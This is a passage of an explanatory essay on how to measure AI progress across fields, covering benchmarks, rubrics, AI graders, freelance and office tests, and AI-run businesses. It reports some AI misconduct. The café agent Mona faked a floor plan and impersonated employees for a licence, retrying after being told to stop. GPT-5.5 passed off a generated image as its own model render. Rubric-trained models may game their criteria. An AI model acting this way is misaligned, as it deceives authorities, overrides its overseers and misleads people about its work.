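Commercial interest adds to the imbalance. One commenter on Newman's essay attributed the models' unusual skill at coding to fast feedback and to the extra effort companies had put into it. Companies have since begun to invest heavily in specialised training data for other industries. AI could therefore improve in more fields because developers pay for training in each one, even if little skill carries over between them.

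In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), Yin, Fu and colleagues measured how much the gains from training carry over in small models. They trained copies of one model on 5,000 questions each, varying only the kind of question and the kind of reward.

| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Coding (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics questions with an automatic check | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
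| Open-ended questions with a reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Training on mathematics improved conversation considerably, but only to about half the level that open-ended training reached. Adding more checkable questions did not help, since a model trained on 46 times as many scored 30.3%. Open-ended training improved mathematics and coding almost as much as mathematics training did. These results count against the strongest version of the slow scenario, in which nothing carries over, but they also suggest that checkable tasks alone will not produce broad ability. The largest models may behave differently, and another AI model judged the conversations.

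### Measuring work that has no answer key

Julius Simonelli asked how anyone could know that AI had not improved at hard-to-measure tasks such as poetry, and Newman had no good answer. Simonelli saw no reason to call poetry a weakness of the models. Anecdotes can't settle the matter because, as Newman noted, they exist for almost any claim about AI. He knew of one commentator who was impressed by o1-pro's answer about Beethoven and the development of the piano.

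Votes are one alternative. On the Arena website, members of the public compare two models' answers and choose the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University, gives the top model a rating of 1,322 in early 2023 and 1,503 in March 2026. By the chess formula, a lead of 181 points means that voters would prefer the newer model about 74% of the time:

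1 / (1 + 10^(−181/400)) ≈ 0.74

After three years of progress, then, voters would still choose the old model's answer about one time in four. AI may have improved only modestly at what the public asks, or many questions may be so easy that both answers are good, and the votes can't show which. Developers can also adapt their models to the site's voters. Still, the ratings measure something different from reasoning tests, since *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) found that models with higher ARC-AGI scores did not necessarily do better on Arena. Experts would notice faults that the public misses, but their time is expensive and they often disagree, as the audits of HLE showed even for questions with definite answers.

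Rubrics make graders more consistent by dividing quality into explicit criteria, but they leave out whatever is hard to put into words. Developers also increasingly use rubrics as training rewards, as in *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026). A model trained this way may learn to satisfy the criteria without producing better work. If it does, its rubric score is as weak a sign of broad progress as a mathematics score.

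AI graders are cheap, but they may share the biases and weaknesses of the models they grade. Yin and colleagues chose their main judge because its verdicts resembled those of GPT-4, which does not show that it agrees with skilled readers. Models trained with a reward model also wrote longer answers, and a judge may mistake length for quality. When Yin and colleagues used a second conversation test that discounts length and formatting, open-ended training still scored higher, 77.0% to 62.8%.

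Field trials avoid most of these problems by measuring what people do or achieve with AI. But they take months and need many participants, so companies have usually replaced the models by the time the results appear.

### What correlated scores can show

If models that do well in one field also do well in others, a single general ability may be improving. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models. A rank correlation of 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means their orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 for pairs in different fields. One passage in Epoch's methods swaps the two figures, but the gap is small either way. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, likewise found positive correlations between all 28 pairs of eight benchmarks.

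Part of this agreement comes from time, since a model from 2019 will rank below one from 2025 on almost any test. Similarly, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children aged five to fifteen because both increase with age, not because tall children learn words faster. Models released at about the same time provide a stricter comparison, and the tests agree less on how to rank them. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the models tested on ARC-AGI-3 but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on HLE.

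Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* measures the common factor as the weighted sum of scores that best separates the models. This sum accounts for about half of the variation among them, and all its large weights have the same sign. Epoch describes two kinds of world that would produce this pattern. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all.

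A second, much weaker factor slightly favours the contingent world. It separated Anthropic's Claude models, which were good at using computers and other multi-step tasks, from models that did better at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch suspected that Claude was weaker at mathematics because Anthropic had concentrated on coding. Claude Fable 5 led the corrected FrontierMath in June 2026, so that weakness did not last. But an outsider can't tell whether Claude improved at mathematics because Anthropic had begun to train harder on it or because the model had improved generally.

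Epoch proposes testing models on an unusual skill to see whether their scores rise with the common factor. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure which skills are unusual. The existing correlations also cover only tasks that someone has built a benchmark for, and most of those have checkable answers.

### Time horizons in other fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon method to nine existing benchmarks. The best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in science questions, contest mathematics and software, and these horizons doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. A hundredfold increase takes 6.6 doublings, or just over two years at four months per doubling, which is consistent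 with METR's estimate that computer use was about two years behind.

Computer use has improved quickly since then, which shows that a field can start far behind and still catch up fast. Stanford HAI reports that accuracy on OSWorld, one of the two computer-use tests that METR examined, rose from about 12% to 66.3%, within six points of human performance.

Driving improved much more slowly. Tesla's system took about 20 months to double its horizon, and at that pace a hundredfold improvement would take 11 years. If most physical work followed the same trend, AI would be unlikely to meet Newman's standard for AGI within a few years. But a slow trend doesn't rule out useful products. By 2025, Tesla's rival Waymo provided about 450,000 driverless trips a week in five American cities, with people ready to take over remotely when necessary.

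METR found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential, but its data were rough. When it had only a model's overall score, it assumed that success declined with task length as steeply as in its own software tests. It also expected real tasks to be harder than benchmark tasks, which are easy to run and score and therefore easy to train on. The nine benchmarks barely test the main skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

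### A contest of persuasion

Persuasion has no single correct answer to check against, and some people do it professionally. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a human or AI persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

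The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted opinion 8.3 points relative to the control group, and AI shifted it 4.6 points more. AI also beat professional canvassers from a fundraising firm by 5.9 points. In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the firm had raised money for seven years. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

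AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it only tied with debaters who had practised against it and studied what it would have said in their place. Across all the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

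This is still good evidence of breadth, because even the restricted AI matched some of the world's best debaters, whereas earlier systems had failed to match professionals. It is weaker evidence of judgement, because making many claims regardless of their accuracy would be a serious fault in a lawyer or an adviser. After five to ten months, AI's effect on opinion had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months.

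The task was also simpler than most messy work. It was one conversation with a paid stranger that ended in a single number, which a developer could use as a training reward.

### Novices in a laboratory, clocks and household robots

A trial in a biology laboratory found much less benefit. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025. The participants worked for eight weeks without human guidance, and the staff who assessed their results didn't know who had used AI. The main outcome was success in all three core tasks, which included growing cells and assembling DNA. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) succeeded.

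Leading models had already outperformed experts on some biology benchmarks. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and novices couldn't easily recognise these mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

But the trial could have missed a substantial benefit from AI, because with only nine successes it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group had a 68.8% success rate in growing cells, compared with 55.3% for the others, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. In an analysis added afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The trial is good evidence that benchmark scores exaggerated how much the models of mid-2025 could help a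 beginner, but much weaker evidence about an expert who can spot errors, or about the models of late 2026.

Stanford HAI reports that the best model read analogue clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. The reason is probably that no company had put much effort into clocks and skill at mathematics did not carry over to them. A lack of feedback can't explain the failure, because a program could easily draw millions of practice clocks and mark the answers. Stanford HAI also reports that robots completed only 12% of real household tasks, although success on a test of simulated robot manipulation had reached 89.4%. The difficulty seems to be that real homes are unpredictable.

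Evidence from the professions is mixed. Models scored between 60% and 90% on tests of tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning. These scores are evidence of competence well beyond mathematics, but the tests include only tasks that someone has already defined and made scorable.

### The jagged frontier

Researchers call this uneven pattern the jagged frontier. The name comes from an experiment with 758 consultants, which *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) recounts. Consultants who used a model did much better on tasks it could handle but worse on a similarly difficult task that it could not. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) explains that even a model with high average performance may answer one question correctly and give a confident wrong answer to a similar-looking one, so users can't easily tell when to rely on it.

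One view is that the unevenness is temporary. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* notes that nearly all the failures it discusses belong to models that companies have since replaced, and recommends retesting each failure on every new model. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, see lasting human advantages in long tasks, new kinds of problem, knowing when one is wrong, learning from few examples and physical action, though they acknowledge the gaps have been shrinking.

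Several weaknesses that seemed stubborn have faded. Margondai and colleagues called the human lead on ARC-AGI-2, the second set of grid puzzles, more durable than others because the best commercial systems were still far behind at the end of 2025. Kirgis (2026) reports in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* that models had made rapid progress on the puzzles by March 2026. Kirgis also describes a test of common sense, with questions such as how many ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan after three minutes. The model o1 scored about half as well as able high-school pupils, but about a year and a half later the best models had reached roughly human level.

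Other weaknesses have changed form or persisted. Earlier models were overconfident on a web-search test, but GPT-5.4 was underconfident, reporting 25% confidence when it was right about 75% of the time. GPT-5.4 also invented answers more often than GPT-5.2 on a test that let models decline to answer. Claude Opus 4.6 lost a game of noughts and crosses to a user, although it had worked out how to play on an online whiteboard.

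The record so far supports the passing-stage view for on-screen tasks that are easy to score, but less so for physical work. It doesn't show that AI abilities will even out, because developers may be closing gaps one at a time, after each failure becomes well known. A single embarrassing mistake is therefore weak evidence of slow progress, but the evidence is much stronger if the mistake persists through several generations of models despite serious efforts to fix it.

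### Choosing the fields before the scores

Companies publicise their models' successes, while benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract attention, as Epoch AI notes. An observer who collects results as they appear in the news will therefore get a distorted sample in both directions. It is safer to choose the fields first:

1. List work that people are paid to do, including physical work, before looking for benchmarks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) divides human cognition into ten areas, such as reasoning, memory and perception, which can help to reveal omissions.
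2. Choose at least one field from each cell of the table below. The examples are matters of judgement. Improvement in the bottom right-hand cell is the best evidence that skill carries over, because neither easy feedback nor commercial effort explains it well.

| | Strong commercial reason to train | Weak commercial reason to train |
|---|---|---|
| **A program can check the result** | Programming | Reading analogue clocks |
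| **No program can check the result** | Legal advice | Poetry |

3. For each field, decide on the measure, the graders and the human comparison. Where possible, use outcomes such as donations or finished laboratory work. Otherwise, use expert graders who don't know which work came from AI.
4. Write down the result to expect by a particular date if progress is fast, and the result to expect if it is slow.
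5. Look up every field on the same day, and note which model and harness produced each score. Where nobody has run a good test, record the result as missing, which is different from a failure.
6. Keep the same fields for the next round and repeat the tests on new models, including the tests that earlier models failed.

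## Testing performance on real work

A freelance designer or an office manager has to find out what somebody wants, gather the material and deliver something that person will accept. Their problems rarely have a stored answer. Researchers have built tests that cover different amounts of this work, from writing a single document to running a café. As the tests come closer to a whole job, AI does worse and the results become harder to compare from year to year.

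### Office tasks with full instructions

OpenAI's test GDPval measures how well AI does office work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, chose 44 occupations that people do mostly on a computer. These pay the most in total wages within the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, 220 of which are public. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, summarise a few of the tasks. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a quotation from a price list and international standards. In another, a supervisor at a firm of private investigators turns two field reports into a report on an insurance claim.

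The judges are professionals from the same occupation. They see the request and rank two or more unlabelled pieces of work, including one by a human expert. Each comparison takes over an hour. In the first round, in autumn 2025, they rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as the expert's or better 47.6% of the time, the highest figure among seven models. Opus 4.1 did especially well on the look of its documents and slides, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. Poor presentation also seems to have lowered GPT-5's score, since telling it to check its files for faults, mainly in their layout, raised its win rate by 5 points.

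GDPval leaves out much of what makes office work difficult. Each request contains all the necessary context, and the model answers once, without having to talk to a colleague or use a company's own software. Patwardhan and colleagues also tested shorter requests that left out details such as where in the files to find the data. GPT-5 did worse on these, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

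A high win rate also saves less time than it might seem to, because somebody has to check the work. An expert took 404 minutes on average to do a public task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 needed only about 4.5 minutes, but it won just 39% of comparisons. If the expert redoes every task on which the model falls short, the expected time is:

model's time + review + (1 − win rate) × expert's time = 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

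That is only 1.12 times faster than working without AI. At a win rate of 95%, the same formula gives 134 minutes, which is three times faster, and most of that time is spent on review. The human times are uncertain too. The experts reported a median of 5 hours for the public tasks, whereas *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) gives 2.34 hours.

### When AI replaces the human judges

GDPval scores have risen quickly, but the judges have changed.

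| Date | Model | Judges | Work as good as the expert's or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Human professionals | 47.6% |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Human professionals | 74% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | AI models | More than 95% |

The last figure comes from Wiblin, who reports that AI graders preferred the human's answer to Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. He adds that a human panel might well have been less favourable to the model. But less than a year earlier, AI graders still preferred the human work, so he is confident that the models have improved a lot.

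OpenAI's automated grader agreed with human experts on 66% of comparisons, while the experts agreed with one another on 71%. These figures don't show whether the grader's mistakes tend to favour AI work or human work. Mistakes in both directions partly cancel out over many comparisons, but a grader that favours AI work raises the models' scores. If it favours newer models more than older ones, it also exaggerates the rate of progress.

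The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* found this problem on another test, the Remote Labor Index. The Center built an AI judge and adjusted it until it accepted about as much of four earlier models' work as people had (3.3%). When applied to two newer models, the same judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, whereas people had accepted 6.3% and 8.3%. Opus 4.8's acceptance rate was thus about two and a half times that of the earlier models when people judged the work, but nearly six times when the AI did. The AI judge still ranked the models in almost the right order.

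GDPval's documents are easier to inspect than the design files in the Remote Labor Index, so its AI graders may make smaller errors. Until professionals also grade the newer models' work, it will be unclear how much of the rise from 74% to over 95% came from better work rather than the switch to AI graders. An outsider can rely on the rise from 47.6% to 74%, which took only a few months. The later figure suggests further improvement, but its size is unknown.

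As of February, another version of the test, GDPval-AA, used an AI model to compare the systems' work with one another's and left out the human work. It could therefore rank models but not measure them against a professional. On Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with a rating of 1866, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. Each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points, so the three are practically level.

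The tasks are also getting older. More than half require research, and Brand and Burnham found that about 5% are set at a date that has passed. One requires an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier for a model that can look up what happened. *Joules-to-GDP* introduces 83 newer tasks from 36 more occupations, with a median of six reference files per task, compared with one in GDPval. However, the paper's results come from the original 220 tasks.

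### Complete freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI; Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI can deliver a whole commissioned project. It contains 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most of them bought from freelancers on Upwork. Each includes the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The projects took people an average of 28.9 hours (median 11.5) and cost an average of $633. One client wanted a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a recorded voice, and another wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone.

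Three people compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. Mazeika and colleagues report that the judges agreed 94.4% of the time. This is weak evidence that the judgments are reliable, because almost all the work was bad enough to reject. Two judges who each accepted 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. However, Mazeika and colleagues audit every piece of AI work that the judges accept, which should catch most false successes.

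The best system in the first round, an agent called Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. These were cheaper than average, accounting for $1,720 of the $143,991 that clients had paid for all the projects. Some of the systems' failures were elementary, such as corrupt files, childish pictures or eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

Scores have since risen steeply. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

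| Date | System | Accepted projects | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 6 of 240 | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 of 240 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 of 240 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 38 of 240 | 15.8% |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 50 of 240 | 20.8% |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 51 of 240 | 21.3% |

The October figures come from Scale Labs, which runs the human judging. Opus 5.5 leads Astra by one project. Each score has a standard error of about 2.6 points, using the formula for a proportion, so the two systems are effectively tied.

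Part of the rise came from better harnesses. According to Brand and Burnham, the first systems had one hour per project and little relevant software. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives their budget as $30. In July the Center for AI Safety allowed up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics chip where needed and more than 30 professional applications. It also added a second agent that criticised the work until the first had fixed the faults or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 for most models but $150 for Fable 5, because it costs more to run. Longer time limits and more software can't explain the whole rise, because Claude Opus 4.5 already had both and scored only 3.8%. Somebody would have to run an old model in the new harness to separate the harness's effect from that of better models.

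Even after a generous allowance for the harness, this is better evidence of fast progress than the recent GDPval scores, because people still do the judging and 230 of the 240 projects are private. The work also has no automatic check for quality, so an eightfold rise in a year would be surprising in Newman's slow scenario. But the best systems still fail on almost four projects in five. The Center for AI Safety showed three of Fable 5's attempts, including the advertisement and the ring, and said that none would be acceptable as finished work. GPT-5.5 left its 3D model crude and without surface textures, then passed off a picture from an image generator as a view of it.

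The RLI also gives a reason not to apply METR's time horizons to work in general. METR's method assumes that AI succeeds less often on tasks that take people longer. This held for GDPval, where models did best on tasks that take people under two hours. On the RLI, the success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as tasks took people longer. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art or code that would take a person hours, but they can't transcribe a piece of music that a skilled musician could write down quickly. The pattern is uncertain, because even Fable 5 had only 38 successes. If it holds, a longer time horizon in software won't show which freelance jobs AI can take over next.

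Freelance work suits this kind of test because freelancers often start a job without knowing the client's business. Mazeika and colleagues still had to exclude projects that needed conversation with the client or teamwork, and work whose results take time to appear, such as search-engine marketing. An AI system with a perfect score would therefore still be untested on much of remote work.

### Full completion and partial credit

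OSWorld 2.0 is a newer version of the computer-use test OSWorld. One published score of 20.6% on the new version counts only tasks that the system completed in full, while a later score of 72.6% includes partial credit for unfinished tasks. The scores measure different things, so putting them on one chart would misleadingly suggest that AI had become three and a half times as good at using a computer.

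Suppose that each task has five parts and that a system succeeds on each part 72.6% of the time, independently of the others. With partial credit, it scores 72.6%. The share of tasks that it completes in full is:

0.726 × 0.726 × 0.726 × 0.726 × 0.726 = 0.726⁵ ≈ 20.2%

The same system could therefore produce both scores almost exactly. Real tasks vary in length, and a system that fails one part is more likely to fail the next, so the two scores would be related differently in practice. The example shows only that the two published figures need not reflect any progress. Measuring progress requires two scores calculated by the same rule.

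Full completion is closer to what an employer needs before handing over a task, but partial credit shows improvement sooner, when almost every attempt still falls short. The RLI uses a similar approach alongside its main score, in which judges compare two systems' work and choose which is closer to being acceptable. In 2025, the ratings from these comparisons were improving from model to model while success rates stayed near zero.

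A model can also operate a computer well but slowly. Kirgis wrote in March 2026 that scores on computer-use tests had roughly doubled in six months, but the models were still so slow that most people would prefer to do the work themselves. Slowness matters less if an agent is cheap and can work unattended overnight.

### A month of office work

Some newer tests add the clutter of a real office. APEX-Agents has 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law that take experts about two hours on average. The agent must find what it needs in a file system full of duplicates, half-finished projects and papers about other clients. An AI model checks the results against a list of required facts. In February 2026, the best score was 30%, while GPT-5.2 Pro had 74% on GDPval. The clutter alone can't explain the difference, because the task writers also revised the tasks to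 make them harder for AI.

AA-Briefcase, which appeared in July 2026, tests agents on assignments that represent a month's work in fields such as product management and industry strategy. The agent has to sort through thousands of disorganised files, weigh conflicting demands from different people and produce long, complex documents. Fable 5, the leader at launch, did many individual tasks well but completed everything in an assignment only about 3% of the time.

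This score also depends heavily on the rule. If an assignment had 50 independent requirements (an invented number), a system that met each one 93% of the time would meet all 50 in less than 3% of assignments. Experienced managers would surely miss some requirements too. The 3% score is good evidence that nobody should leave such work to an agent unchecked, but we can't tell from it how far the agent is from a human manager until people attempt the same assignments under the same rule.

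### Running a business

Producing a document or design is a task with a clear end. A manager also has to decide what to do next, deal with the results of earlier decisions and handle problems that nobody listed in advance. Several projects have given AI this kind of responsibility, and Wiblin describes their status in early July 2026.

In the Vending-Bench 2 simulation, a model starts with $500 and a vending machine and tries to make as much money as it can by ordering stock, setting prices and bargaining with suppliers. The score is the final bank balance, so it doesn't depend on judges who might disagree. Balances rose from about $1,000 in mid-2025 to about $10,000 a year later. The designers estimate, without having run a trial, that a good human player could make over $60,000. The models' main weakness is that they don't stop to work out how to win. According to Wiblin, the best approach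 is rather odd and involves talking suppliers into nearly free stock and selling only items with very high margins, such as family-sized bags of crisps. Some recent models have also scored lower because their developers trained them to behave more ethically, so a lower balance doesn't always mean less ability.

The AI Village gives groups of models projects in the real world. They have raised $2,000 for charity, sold $200 of merchandise, recruited 39 people for an experiment, found 98 subscribers for a newsletter and organised an event in a San Francisco park that 23 people attended. Earlier models forgot what they were doing and needed people to intervene. The newer ones get further but spend too much time planning. The project is good for discovering how agents fail, but nobody can calculate a rate of progress from it because it has no fixed score or human comparison, and its organisers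 have changed the models, goals and set-up along the way.

Andon Labs has gone furthest by putting AI agents in charge of two real businesses. Mona manages a café in Stockholm, and Luna, which runs on Claude, manages a shop in San Francisco.

| | Café in Stockholm | Shop in San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Time in operation | About two months | About three months |
| Opening bank balance | $18,000 | $94,000 |
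| Balance in early July 2026 | $2,000 | $64,000 |
| Average fall per month | $8,000 | $10,000 |

Mona hired two baristas, manages them through a messaging service and arranged electricity and broadband. By July the café had sold $10,378 worth of coffee and pastries. If all that money went into the account, the café had spent about $26,000. Mona sometimes misses the deadline for the day's order, which leaves the café without food or coffee. Mona also ordered 120 eggs, although the café can't cook them, and switched the sandwiches to tinned tomatoes because fresh ones kept going bad.

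Some of Mona's mistakes were more serious. It made up a floor plan for the application to put tables outside. It also impersonated an Andon Labs employee to apply for an alcohol licence, and when people told it to stop, it tried again under another employee's name. An owner could tolerate surplus eggs, but the business could lose its licence if its manager deceives the authorities.

Luna handles the shop's daily business fairly well, though it struggles with staff schedules. It once ordered too many toilet seats for the bathroom and put the extras on sale. Most of the shop's money has gone on rent. Luna's larger weakness is that it does almost no long-term strategic planning. Poor strategy also limits models' performance in Vending-Bench 2.

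Both businesses were losing cash, but new businesses often spend heavily at first, and many cafés with human managers close within a few years. Without similar human-managed businesses for comparison, we can't confidently attribute the losses to AI. A business that stayed profitable for a year would be stronger evidence. With the probabilities invented for that example at the beginning, an unprofitable year multiplies the odds of fast progress by 0.4 / 0.9, or 0.44. Neither business had run for a full year by July, and the café seemed likely to run out of money before it did.

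### Research questions and a large software port

AI research includes both well-defined and messy tasks. In March 2026, Kirgis described an experiment in which leading models had ten hours and one graphics chip to train small language models. They could check the small models' average score as often as they liked, and they raised it from 7.5% to as much as 23.2%. Versions that the small models' developers had trained with far greater resources scored 51.1%. The leading models did much worse on a set of engineering problems that had each delayed OpenAI's own work by more than a day. The best model solved only 8.3% of them.

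In a July study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues tested something closer to a researcher's whole job. They gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two papers are a tiny sample, and authors may be hard on an approach that differs from their own. Still, we would expect this outcome if agents can now build almost any experiment but are less good at choosing which one to build and judging what it shows. The same agents might have looked like capable researchers on a test that scored only working code.

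A much larger project went very well. Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, used AI agents to port it, which means rewriting it for a different language or system while keeping its behaviour the same. With one engineer supervising, the agents produced 535,496 lines in 11 days. That is nearly 49,000 lines a day, far more than a person could write or even read carefully.

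Several features of a port make this possible. The old program shows what the new one should do, so nobody has to discover what the client wants. Tests written for the old version can check the new one, and the agent learns within minutes from a failed test that something is wrong. Many agents can work on separate parts at once. Mistakes do little harm as long as the old version stays in use until the new one is ready. A supervisor who knows the program can settle the few questions that the tests don't answer.

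Mona has none of these advantages when it orders eggs. The decision is tiny compared with porting half a million lines of code, but the agent has to know that the café can't cook, and no test fails when it forgets. A task can therefore be hard because it is messy, even if it is small. The Bun port is strong evidence that agents can now handle very large jobs, whereas Newman's slow scenario did not expect them to handle tasks longer than a few hours. Because a port is about as clean as a large job can be, it is only weak evidence about messy work. The port also needed a skilled person, though one such person can clearly accomplish more than before.

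### Whether the gap is closing

AI is much better at clean tasks than at messy ones, and it is improving at both. Wiblin thinks the models still fail at messy work, but no longer catastrophically. He points out that no test measures whether they are improving faster on clean tasks or on messy ones, and he considers this one of the most important open questions in forecasting AGI. If the gap is closing, the training that made AI a superb programmer may also make it a competent manager within a few years. If the gap is widening, AI could become superhuman at coding and mathematics but remain mediocre at running a small business, much as in the slow scenario.

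The scores so far aren't enough to answer the question, because they have no common unit. Nobody knows how to convert dollars in Vending-Bench 2 into points on GDPval. Saturation can also create a false impression that the gap is closing. Scale Labs lists a top score of 99.4% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a test of software engineering, compared with 21.3% on the RLI. The coding score can hardly rise any further, so every gain on the RLI now narrows the difference, even if AI is still improving faster at coding.

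Even with the same unit, the answer can depend on how one measures the gap. Suppose that professionals prepare a clean and a messy version of each of 200 jobs, and that two models get these invented scores:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean version | 50% | 80% |
| Messy version | 5% | 20% |
| Gap in percentage points | 45 | 60 |
| Odds of success on clean ÷ odds on messy | 19 | 16 |

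The gap has widened in percentage points but narrowed in odds. Neither measure is wrong.

Researchers could measure the gap between the clean and messy versions in months, so that the result doesn't depend on the scoring scale. They could record when AI first matches a junior professional on each version, then do the same for an experienced professional and a leading expert. If AI reaches the junior level on the messy versions 24 months later than on the clean ones, but the experienced level only 12 months later, the gap is closing. METR estimated a delay of this kind when it put computer use about two years behind other fields, though it used separate benchmarks rather than matched tasks.

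The clean and messy versions would have to describe the same job and differ only in the mess. Patwardhan and colleagues did this on a small scale when they shortened GDPval's requests. A fuller version could bury the important files among irrelevant ones, as APEX-Agents does, or leave a vital fact with a colleague whom the agent must think to ask. The client could also change the requirements halfway through, and the agent might learn the result of a decision only weeks later. HiL-Bench already tests whether agents notice missing information and ask about it. Scale Labs reports scores of 79.7% for Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 and 65.3% for GPT-6 Astra.

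Professionals would also have to do both versions, because clutter and vague instructions slow people down too. The same human judges should grade old and new models' work in one mixed batch, without knowing which is which, so that a change in their standards affects every model equally. The researchers would have to keep old models available, give every model the same harness and budget, and use many jobs. With 200 jobs of each version, the 15-point change in the example has a standard error of about 5.6 points if the results are independent, so it would be detectable, but a 5-point change would not.

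A company that can simulate confused clients and cluttered files, and score the results automatically, can also train a model on millions of these simulations. The model may then get good at the simulations without getting good at real office work, and better simulation design can't entirely remove this weakness. Real businesses are a useful check, but two are too few. A better trial would open perhaps 20 similar shops and randomly assign each an AI or human manager. If each shop lost money as fast as the San Francisco one did, the trial would cost about $600,000 every three months, a small sum for the companies whose systems it would test.

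## Checking whether success is consistent

Two AI systems can both average 60% success but differ in consistency. A steady system always succeeds at the same six tasks in ten and always fails at the other four, while an erratic system has a 60% chance of success on each attempt at any task. A company can test the steady system, give it the tasks it does well and leave the rest to people, but somebody has to check every result from the erratic system.

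In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) give the example of an airline's AI agent that receives the same refund request five times, approves it three times and refuses it twice. They argue that such failures matter less when a person reviews the work, which is how coding assistants could spread despite their faults. An agent that fails unpredictably at one task in ten may be a useful assistant, but it should not work alone. Newman's standard for AGI requires AI to replace people, so it depends on consistency as well as average performance.

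A system that succeeds every time at one task may still fail when the user rewords the request, brings a similar task or tries to trick it, so each of these cases needs its own test.

### Repeated attempts at the same task

Suppose a system has probability p of succeeding at a task and makes k independent attempts. Then:

success in all k attempts = p^k

success in at least one of k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

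Researchers average these over all the tasks in a test and write them as pass^k (success in all k attempts) and pass@k (success in at least one). With five attempts, the erratic system scores 8% on pass^5 and 99% on pass@5, while the steady system scores 60% on both. *Claw-Eval* (2026) explains that a wide gap between the two scores means a system can sometimes do a task, but not consistently.

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 20 attempts at each of 507 customer-service and office-support tasks, such as refunding part of an order or updating an insurance claim. In each attempt, the model talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database. A program then checks the database, and any wrong, missing or extra change counts as a failure.

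| Model | Average success | Tasks solved in all 20 attempts | In some | In none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

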